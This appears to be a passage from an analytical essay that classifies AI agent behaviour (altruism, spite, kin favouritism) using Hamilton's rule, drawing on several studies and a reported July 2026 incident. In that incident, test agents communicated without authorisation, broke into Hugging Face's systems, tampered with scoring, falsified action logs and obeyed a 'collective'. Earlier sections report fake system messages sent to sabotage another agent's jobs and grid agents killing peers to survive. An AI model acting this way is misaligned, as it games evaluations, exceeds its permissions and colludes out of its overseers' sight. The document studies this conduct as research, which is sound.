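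In the other four settings, Cassel and colleagues openly assume the gain, on the grounds that what is good for a person, such as kind treatment, is good for a model. Some of the help could hardly have reached its recipient. The experiment-design agents only wrote code, which nobody ran on the models concerned, and even if somebody had, 35% of the credited debriefing messages would never have been delivered to the subject. In the chat setting, the struggling peer was trying to prove a theorem, and only 4 of 500 peers succeeded, so offers of help can have led to very few finished proofs.

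Cassel and colleagues tested whether Opus 4.8, acting as a conversation monitor, would intervene less often when told that intervening would leave more conversations unreviewed. The results differed between conversations. In three of them, Opus always intervened when 0 or 1 other conversations would go unreviewed, but the rate fell to 68% at 10, 48% at 30 and 18% at 200. In three others, it intervened at least 80% of the time regardless of the number.

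Hamilton's rule would lead us to expect help to become rarer as the helper loses more by giving it, but here the loss falls on the people and agents in the unreviewed conversations. The monitor loses nothing unless we treat completed reviews as its own interest. If we don't, intervening helps one party and leaves others worse off. There was also no real queue, since the loss existed only as a sentence in the prompt.

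### Favouring one's own kind

An animal that recognises relatives by a cue such as smell or location can help the wrong individual, and models can be misled by a name in a similar way. In the purchasing setting, Cassel and colleagues varied both the recipient's actual model and the name Opus 4.8 saw, and ran 80 sessions for each combination. The figures show how often Opus gave.

| Recipient's actual model | Shown as Claude Opus 4.8 | Shown as GPT-5.5 |
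|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 26% |

GPT-5.5 under Opus's name received funds in 51% of sessions, while Opus under GPT-5.5's name received them in 15%. Averaged over the names, the recipient's actual model made almost no difference (37% against 39%). The name changes how often gifts are made and who receives them, but the gifts in every cell of the table count as altruism, because the giver gives up at least one item and pays for the recipient's whole list.

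Opus also favoured its own kind in other settings, but less reliably. It gave test capacity to another Opus in 75% of sessions and to other models in 26%. A repeat of the Opus pairing gave 68%. As a monitor, it initially intervened in 85% of cases for recipients with its own name and 63% for the rest, but the gap was under 3 percentage points in a larger repeat.

Grok gave less to other Groks, but this may be because they seldom asked, rather than because Grok is biased against its own model. In the queue setting, Grok recipients asked for resources in only 23% of runs, while other recipients asked in at least 86%, and agents that don't ask seldom receive resources from any helper. Across all pairs of models, only offers of help to a struggling peer were clearly more common within the same model (20% against 7%), and that difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the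 number of tests.

A stated similarity can have the same effect as a name. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and collected ten decisions at each level. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

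Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell back to zero.

Most of the models' written reasoning suggests that this is not kin-directed altruism. A second model checked the reasoning for 17 possible justifications. It found that the agent's own payoff was an important consideration for every model and that concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. Many of the agents treated the similarity score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice.

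To see how that works, take a dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. If the other player follows a switch to cooperation with probability s, the switch changes the first player's expected payoff by

2s − 1,

which is positive when s is above one half. That is also the threshold that Kundu and colleagues derive for their own game. The condition s × 2 > 1 has the form of Hamilton's rule with similarity in place of relatedness. But the benefit in Hamilton's rule goes to a relative, whereas the 2 points here come back to the actor.

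The five-step procedure would still classify cooperation as altruism. If a researcher makes one agent cooperate in half the runs and defect in the other half, the other agent's choice stays the same, because it cannot see what the first agent did. By cooperating, the first agent loses 1 point and the second gains 2. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's would expect to gain by cooperating, and would call the act mutual benefit.

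Philosophers disagree about which calculation a rational player should use. *Causal* decision theory counts only what a choice causes, while *evidential* decision theory also counts what the choice indicates. Researchers who want to know what one act changes need the causal comparison. The answer is different if they treat the actor as a disposition that both copies share, because changing the disposition from defection to cooperation changes both choices. Each copy then gains 1 point compared with mutual defection.

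Kundu and colleagues also tested a worthless cue, telling five models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100%.

### Attack, punishment and spite

Harm is easier to classify when the attacker takes something. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents on a grid where they spent energy and died when it ran out. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source. Each agent could share energy with the other, or kill it and take its energy.

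GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83% of trials. The rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

An agent that stays in place uses 1 unit of energy per step, so the 20 units it takes from a victim can keep it alive for 20 more steps. Counted in steps survived, the attack is selfish. Sharing is altruistic, but selection doesn't favour it even between clones, because each unit given adds one step to the recipient's life and takes one from the giver's. The recipient could gain much more than the giver lost, though, if the gift kept it alive until energy arrived from outside.

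Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as signs of a survival instinct, but classifying them as selfish doesn't depend on that interpretation. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% when the prompt described the same situation as a game. This casts some doubt on the interpretation, because a survival instinct might be expected to depend less on the wording.

Spite requires an actor that harms another at a loss to itself and gets nothing back. Punishment experiments come closest to testing it. In one design from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model and its partner each start with 100 points, and either can give the other 50, which is doubled for the recipient. The model is told that it gave and its partner did not. It can then do nothing or remove 30 points from the partner, giving up 1 of its own points for every 5 removed. In another version,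 the model can punish one of two other participants.

When the model punishes its partner, it loses 6 points and the partner loses 30. It has no later round in which to recover the loss, so the act is spite by its effects. Most people would call it retaliation or upholding fairness, and in a longer game the punisher might gain if the partner then behaved better. An experimenter could distinguish retaliation from unprovoked harm by also letting the model punish a partner who did hand over the 50 points.

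*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports behaviour closer to unprovoked harm. Four agents play ten rounds of a public goods game, in which each can contribute to a shared fund. In one condition, they can then pay to punish one another. The agents punished those who contributed most, whereas human groups punish people who contribute little. Each extra unit contributed was associated with 0.62 more units of punishment received among models with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 among those with 7 billion and 0.41 among those with 14 billion.

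Where the pattern was strongest, it appeared in the first round, before anyone had penalised anyone, so it can't have been retaliation. Replacing "punishment" with words such as "fee" or "deduction" did not explain it either. Both the punisher and its target lose points, and the penalties did not increase cooperation in a way that might have made up for the punisher's loss.

This may count as spite because of its effects, even without any aim to harm. A small model that assigns a large number to whichever participant has the largest would produce the same result.

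A stricter test would rule out these explanations. An agent would meet a stranger once, with no earlier behaviour to respond to and no ranking to win. It could give up 1 point to reduce the stranger's score by 5, give up 1 point to raise it by 5, or do nothing. If it harmed and helped equally often, it would probably not be responding to the payoffs. The experimenter could then change the stranger's name, as in the purchasing test. An agent that gave up points to harm other model families but spared its own would be evidence of spite in Hamilton's sense.

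### Measured effect and apparent motive

Many AI studies sort behaviour by what an agent seems to be trying to do, and their results differ most from Hamilton's when an attempt fails. In the queue setting of Cassel and colleagues, agents tried 153 times to cancel, delay or otherwise interfere with the other agent's jobs, and the scheduler's permissions blocked every attempt. Ten messages, all from Gemini agents waiting for a slot, were disguised as system messages and told the other agent to cancel its jobs. Sorting by motive would make all of these acts selfish, but Hamilton's scheme sorts by effect, so the blocked attempts aren't social acts because they changed nothing for anybody.

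Failed attempts to help disappear in the same way. Agents holding slots tried ten times to raise the priority of the other agent's jobs, and the scheduler refused each time.

An agent can also be wrong about what it would lose by helping. Some agents in the purchasing setting kept their money and said they would otherwise have to give up the first-aid supplies, when they could have given up the desk chairs instead. The grid classifies an act by the actual loss, even though the agent based its decision on the loss it expected.

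Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified behaviour by apparent motive on a larger scale in *Human Values Matter*. They simulated a community of 25 agents that worked in factories, consumed resources every day and could give gifts, attack or send messages. They used prompts to strengthen or weaken values such as benevolence or the desire for power. GPT-5 then marked betrayal, cooperation, deception, misinformation, power-seeking, self-preservation and sycophancy in the logs. Emphasising power correlated with more betrayal and more deception, at 0.87 for each.

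These categories can capture things that the grid omits, such as deception. An agent that sends a friendly message to a weaker one and then attacks it is deceptive as well as selfish, and an analyst looking for dangerous agents will want to know about the deception. But the categories leave out who gained and who lost. Emphasising power also went with more cooperation (a correlation of 0.67), perhaps because agents in this community can recruit each other for attacks. Such an alliance may be mutual benefit among the attackers and selfishness towards the victim.

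A gift is also ambiguous, because it may be altruism if the giver gets nothing back and mutual benefit if it starts an exchange. Zhang and colleagues caution that their labels describe patterns of interaction, not the agents' intentions. They also warn that GPT-5 may share biases with the models whose logs it reads.

Direct evidence shows that a judge's impression of an agent can differ from the agent's conduct. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, had the small model Qwen 2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas, with some prompts encouraging altruistic answers and others selfish ones. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two cases to get a direction associated with altruism. Adding a multiple of this direction to the model's internal activity while it plays a game is called *steering*.

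In the dictator game, the model divides $100 between itself and another player who has no say. Steering raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55. The model loses every dollar it gives, so the gift is altruism at either amount.

Larger offers in the ultimatum game are harder to interpret. The other player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing, so a bigger offer may increase the model's own expected payoff.

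In a game where the model decides how much to pay someone it has harmed, the strongest steering tripled a judge model's altruism rating but raised the payment by only 50%. When Sun and Zhang steered the model towards forgiveness in a trust game, it wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent its partner less money. The judge rated these responses as highly forgiving, so a researcher who classified them by their language would have recorded a change opposite to the change in payoffs.

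An agent's own explanation isn't a reliable guide either. In the purchasing setting, Opus 4.8 called giving to agents with its own family's name the efficient choice in 76% of sessions. When the agents had other names, it said it kept the money out of duty to its task in 87% of sessions. The budgets and prices were the same in both cases.

Cassel and colleagues therefore claim to measure only apparent welfare regard. The helpful acts might come from an aversion to text that expresses distress, a general habit of being helpful, an assumption that the agents share a goal, or a sense of belonging to one collective self. These possible causes don't affect the classification where the researchers counted losses and gains. An agent that gives up two jobs so that another can finish four has acted altruistically, as measured in jobs, whatever led it to do so.

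An agent's motive helps predict what it will do next, and researchers can find evidence of that motive by varying the effects of an act one at a time. Of the 403 gifts in the test-capacity setting, 325 were exactly the amount that would clear the recipient's backlog. This suggests that the givers considered what the recipient needed, although recipients often asked for that amount.

In a variant of the chat setting, Opus 4.8 could reply to an agent struggling with a proof or go on with its own work. The proof stayed the same, and only how upset the agent sounded changed. Opus 4.8 replied to 1 of 150 moderately frustrated messages, and to 142 of 150 in which the agent said it was getting pretty frustrated and had begun to doubt itself. The increase therefore came from the expressed distress, not from any difference in how much a reply could help with the proof.

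## AI agents that gave up their own test scores in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave AI agents a cybersecurity test that it meant each of them to take alone. They found a way to exchange messages, and some risked failing the test in order to learn something that might help the others. The test was not designed to study helping, so an observer has to reconstruct what each agent gave up and what the others gained, much as a field biologist does.

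*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Over six days at OpenAI, they analysed the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. There was too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so their picture of the agents' motives may be too favourable.

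### What the agents did for one another

Each task in the test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

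On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for ideas in a software repository that all the agents could reach. Other agents found it and replied, and 53 of them posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them also helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

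Senders gave up little to provide much of the help. Messages that shared information or ideas outnumbered questions and requests by about two to one. An agent that found a general way to pass impossible tasks could also have used it itself, so searching for one resembles producing the shared goods that benefit a microbe as well as its neighbours. Biologists expect cheaters in such cases. An agent could have concentrated on its own task while urging the others to work on general methods, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding of this kind. They also found very few explicit trades.

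Other help put the helper's own result at risk:

- Some agents left behind small programs that would report on the scoring process after they had submitted their answers. A fault could have interrupted the scoring and failed the agent, and the agent's run ended before any report arrived.
- Some disabled the program they were supposed to attack, to test whether an easier copy would replace it. If it didn't, the agent had almost no chance of passing. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".
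- One agent tried to force its own computing environment to restart. Its transcript ends right afterwards, and the others warned everybody not to repeat the attempt.
- Several agents tested ways of falsifying the record of their own actions. During one such test, seven agents stopped running within five minutes. No other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that the test was the cause.

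An agent with a large computing budget coordinated much of this work, sending about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run the riskier experiments. There is no count of how many agents volunteered or refused. A search for reports from the scoring process found 351 messages, but Wijk and colleagues expect most to be false positives.

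### Help for the sake of others

The simplest reading is that the agents were altruistic towards their peers, and several described their help this way. One that was about to leave a reporting program behind reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that it would never see the result but that leaving the program would be altruistic. Others wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective", and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending.

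The agents' willingness to help depended on the cost to themselves. Agent 49903, which first proposed the reporting programs, built one for itself and deleted it minutes before submitting. It had combined the program with a way of tampering with the scoring, and it estimated that the tampering would matter in fewer than 5% of cases and carried a risk of perhaps more than 20%. Another agent, KAM1196A, promised to disable its target, then tried to put off the experiment for two hours. After a fellow agent urged it to "please honor commit", KAM1196A finally wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but that the total benefit favoured the sacrifice. It is unclear whether it went through with the experiment.

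Such hesitation is compatible with altruism, since under Hamilton's rule, whether to help also depends on the cost. If the payoff is passing the test and the actor is a single agent, a volunteer with a real chance of passing expected to lose and expected the others to gain, so its act was altruism whatever its motive.

### A rule that pays before anyone knows who will lose

Christopher King argued that the sacrifices prove neither altruism nor irrationality, because a purely self-interested agent would want to commit in advance to a scheme in which a few agents lose their chance and the rest learn something valuable. He compared this to counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands one way, the predictor asks you for money. If it lands the other way, the predictor pays you a much larger sum, provided that you would have paid if asked.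 Paying is a loss once the coin has landed against you, but before the toss you can expect to gain from being someone who would pay.

Suppose ten agents each have a 0.2 chance of passing (all numbers here are invented). One agent, chosen at random, gives up its chance of passing in order to run an experiment, and the results raise the other nine agents' chances to 0.6. Before the draw, each agent has a 9/10 chance of being among the nine, so its chance of passing is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, compared with 0.2 without the scheme. But after the draw, the chosen agent's chance falls to 0.

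The label depends on which decision the observer examines.

| Decision | Effect on the actor | Total effect on the other nine | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten adopt the scheme, instead of none, before the draw | +0.34 | +3.06 | Mutual benefit |
| The chosen agent goes through with it, instead of backing out | −0.2 | +3.6 | Altruism |
| One agent joins a draw that the other nine will hold anyway | −0.06 | +0.06 | Altruism |

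In the last row, an agent that stays out still benefits from the experiment, so it has a 0.6 chance of passing instead of 0.54. Joining only takes over part of the others' risk. This is a one-for-one transfer, which selection does not favour. Joining pays the agent only if there is more than a 15% chance that the scheme would collapse without it. (If that chance is q, staying out gives 0.6 − 0.4q, which is less than 0.54 when q is above 0.15.)

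Like the agreement among the three instances with spare computing time, King's scheme works only if it is binding. These agents could press a volunteer to keep its word, but Wijk and colleagues describe no way of forcing it, and they mention no penalty for 49903 when it withdrew. Recruiters also looked for agents with little left to lose instead of drawing lots. An agent with a large budget could still have favoured this arrangement in advance, since it was unlikely to be chosen, but a volunteer at the end of its budget already knew it would be the one to give up its score.

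The agents might still have behaved as if they had made such a commitment if training had taught them to. King at first thought that reinforcement learning would do this. He later accepted an objection that many of its known forms produce agents that consider only what their own choice causes, and so would never sacrifice themselves for the others. He then called the sacrifices "a bit mysterious". The objection fits the policy-gradient example, in which training on individual returns made a sacrifice rarer. It does not rule out that OpenAI rewarded some agents as a group.

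### Agents with nothing left to lose

The volunteers may have given up nothing, because they expected to fail anyway. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. From the published description of ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag this way. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its calculated flag. Recruiters used this idea to persuade volunteers, and the agent that pressed KAM1196A to volunteer said that KAM1196A would lose no scoring value.

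An agent called EARLY provides the most direct support for this reading. It was poisoned but still had a very large budget. When the others asked it to end its run for an experiment, it first worried about giving up its chance, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If its chance really was zero, the sacrifice had no cost.

However, the agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. A volunteer that thought it had nothing to lose may therefore have given up an almost certain pass. The size of the loss depends on what the agent would otherwise have submitted, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine the final submissions closely.

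The other agents' results did not improve either; OpenAI reports that all this effort brought "no improvement on evaluation score". One experiment revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used it to target their own reporting programs more precisely. The coordinator had also hoped that a volunteer's program would reveal whether the volunteer had passed. That could have shown everyone that a calculated flag was enough, and many could then have passed at once, but no such report seems to have arrived.

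Judged by actual results, a volunteer lost either a pass or nothing, and its peers were unaffected, so the act was not social in Hamilton's sense. A biologist would hesitate to judge an alarm call by one occasion when nobody needed the warning, and would average over many calls instead. These experiments, however, took place only once, over a few days.

### Habits carried over from training

The agents may also have been repeating behaviour that had worked during training. OpenAI lets agents delegate work to one another in some of its training tasks. It also found rare cases in which agents that lacked the tools to delegate collaborated through other channels, and it believes this behaviour began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. Unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal research model behind most of the activity. According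 to OpenAI's technical report, this model had trained while an earlier, unintended message board was in use. An agent made the first request on that board on May 12, asking whether others had a file it needed.

This evidence explains why agents looked for one another and shared what they knew. An agent that found a missing file through the board could complete its task, and training would reinforce asking. It explains sacrifice less well, because an agent that ruined its own attempt would have received less reward. OpenAI may have given cooperating agents a shared reward, which can reinforce a sacrifice. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether it did, and OpenAI removed some information about the model's training from the report by Wijk and colleagues.

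Another possibility is that the agents had learned to carry out assignments from other agents. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training in collaboration could explain why they accepted requests from the board. KAM1196A wrote that it should "obey collective", and EARLY agreed only after repeated urging. An obedient agent would volunteer whether or not the experiment was worth losing its test score. But the first reporting programs came from agents that nobody had assigned to the work, so obedience can't explain all the help.

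If the habit usually benefited each agent in training, it was mutual benefit there and misfired in the test, as the habit of punishing strangers may misfire in one-off laboratory games. If training rewarded the group, the habit was already altruism in training, measured by each agent's own score.

### The swarm as the actor

Some agents described the group as a "swarm" or a "collective". One noted that it had moved from its original task to working for the swarm. Because the agents may have treated the swarm as their self, Cassel and colleagues leave open whether they cooperated out of concern for one another's welfare. If the swarm is the actor, the agents' help for one another is not social behaviour.

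The agents' use of "we" is weak evidence for this reading. EARLY worried that a sacrifice would help the "team" but forfeit "our chance", using "our" for itself and "team" for others. KAM1196A weighed its own loss against the benefit to many others. An agent that saw the group's total as its own interest would not have faced this conflict.

The agents also treated one another as separate parties. They accused each other of overwriting shared work, ignored each other's requests to pause and worried about impostors. By July 13, nineteen of them had published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. Biologists sometimes treat an insect colony as a unit even though its workers police each other's eggs, so conflict doesn't rule out a shared identity. But at least two models took part, so identical weights could not have been the basis for an identity shared by all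 the agents.

### The labels side by side

The table sets out the label that follows from each reading. "Expected" means as the agents saw their chances at the time.

| Reading | Actor | Currency | Moment of judgement | Effect on actor | Effect on others | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help for others | One agent | Expected chance of passing | On volunteering | − | + | Altruism |
| Advance rule | One agent | Expected chance of passing | Before anyone knows who will volunteer | + | + | Mutual benefit |
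| Advance rule | One agent | Expected chance of passing | Once chosen | − | + | Altruism |
| Nothing to lose | One agent | Expected chance of passing | On volunteering | 0 | + | None under the 2007 definitions, altruism for Foster |
| Habit, individual rewards | One agent | Its average reward | Over the whole of training | + | + | Mutual benefit, if help usually paid off |
| Habit, group rewards | One agent | Its own score in training | Over the whole of training | − | + | Altruism |
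| Swarm as self | The whole swarm | Expected total of passes | On volunteering | + | Nobody else | Not a social act |
| Any of these | One agent | Actual result | After scoring | − or 0 | 0 | Not a social act |

It seems best to treat each agent as a separate actor, because each submitted its own answer and received its own result. It also seems best to judge the act at the moment of volunteering, since the scheme is meant to classify what an individual does and the agent could still back out then. On those terms, a volunteer with a real chance of passing was altruistic in expectation. It is uncertain how many volunteers had such a chance.

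### What would separate the readings

Existing records could narrow the possibilities. An investigator could list every request for a volunteer and note whether the agent agreed, how much budget it had left and whether it believed it was poisoned. If almost all the volunteers were poisoned or nearly out of budget, and agents with good prospects almost always refused, the nothing-to-lose reading would be much stronger. The final submissions would show what the volunteers actually lost, and OpenAI's training records would show whether cooperating agents shared rewards and whether agents had ever gained by sacrificing an attempt. Some of this evidence may be missing, because many transcripts lack small parts and some end early.

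Experiments could test the motives more directly, by placing an agent in the same situation many times and changing one thing at a time.

- Give the agent a chance of passing of 0, 0.2 or 0.8, and keep the benefit to the others fixed. An agent that only helps when it has nothing to lose would stop helping at 0.2. An altruistic one would help less often as its chance rose, but it might still help at 0.2.
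- Tell the agent in some runs that a random draw selected it, and that it would have benefited if the draw had selected another agent. In other runs, tell it that it was always going to be the volunteer. An agent that follows an advance rule would help only after the draw.
- Have a coordinator order a sacrifice that would clearly help nobody, and in other runs let the agent discover a useful sacrifice that nobody has asked for. An obedient agent would make the useless sacrifice and might overlook the useful one.
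- Train two copies of a model on the same cooperative tasks, one with individual rewards and one with group rewards. If only the second copy gives up its score in a later test without shared rewards, the habit probably came from group rewards.

The swarm reading is the hardest to test. One could let an agent lower its own chance of passing by 0.2 to raise another agent's by 0.25. An agent that cares only about the swarm's total would accept, and one that values its peers at half its own worth would refuse. But an altruist that values a peer's pass exactly as highly as its own would also accept. The altruist and the swarm agent would make the same choice in every such trade, so the experimenter would need evidence from inside the model to tell them apart.

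OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the internal model and restricted researchers' access to it. Unless the company reverses this, outside researchers would have to run the experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only a small share of the agents.
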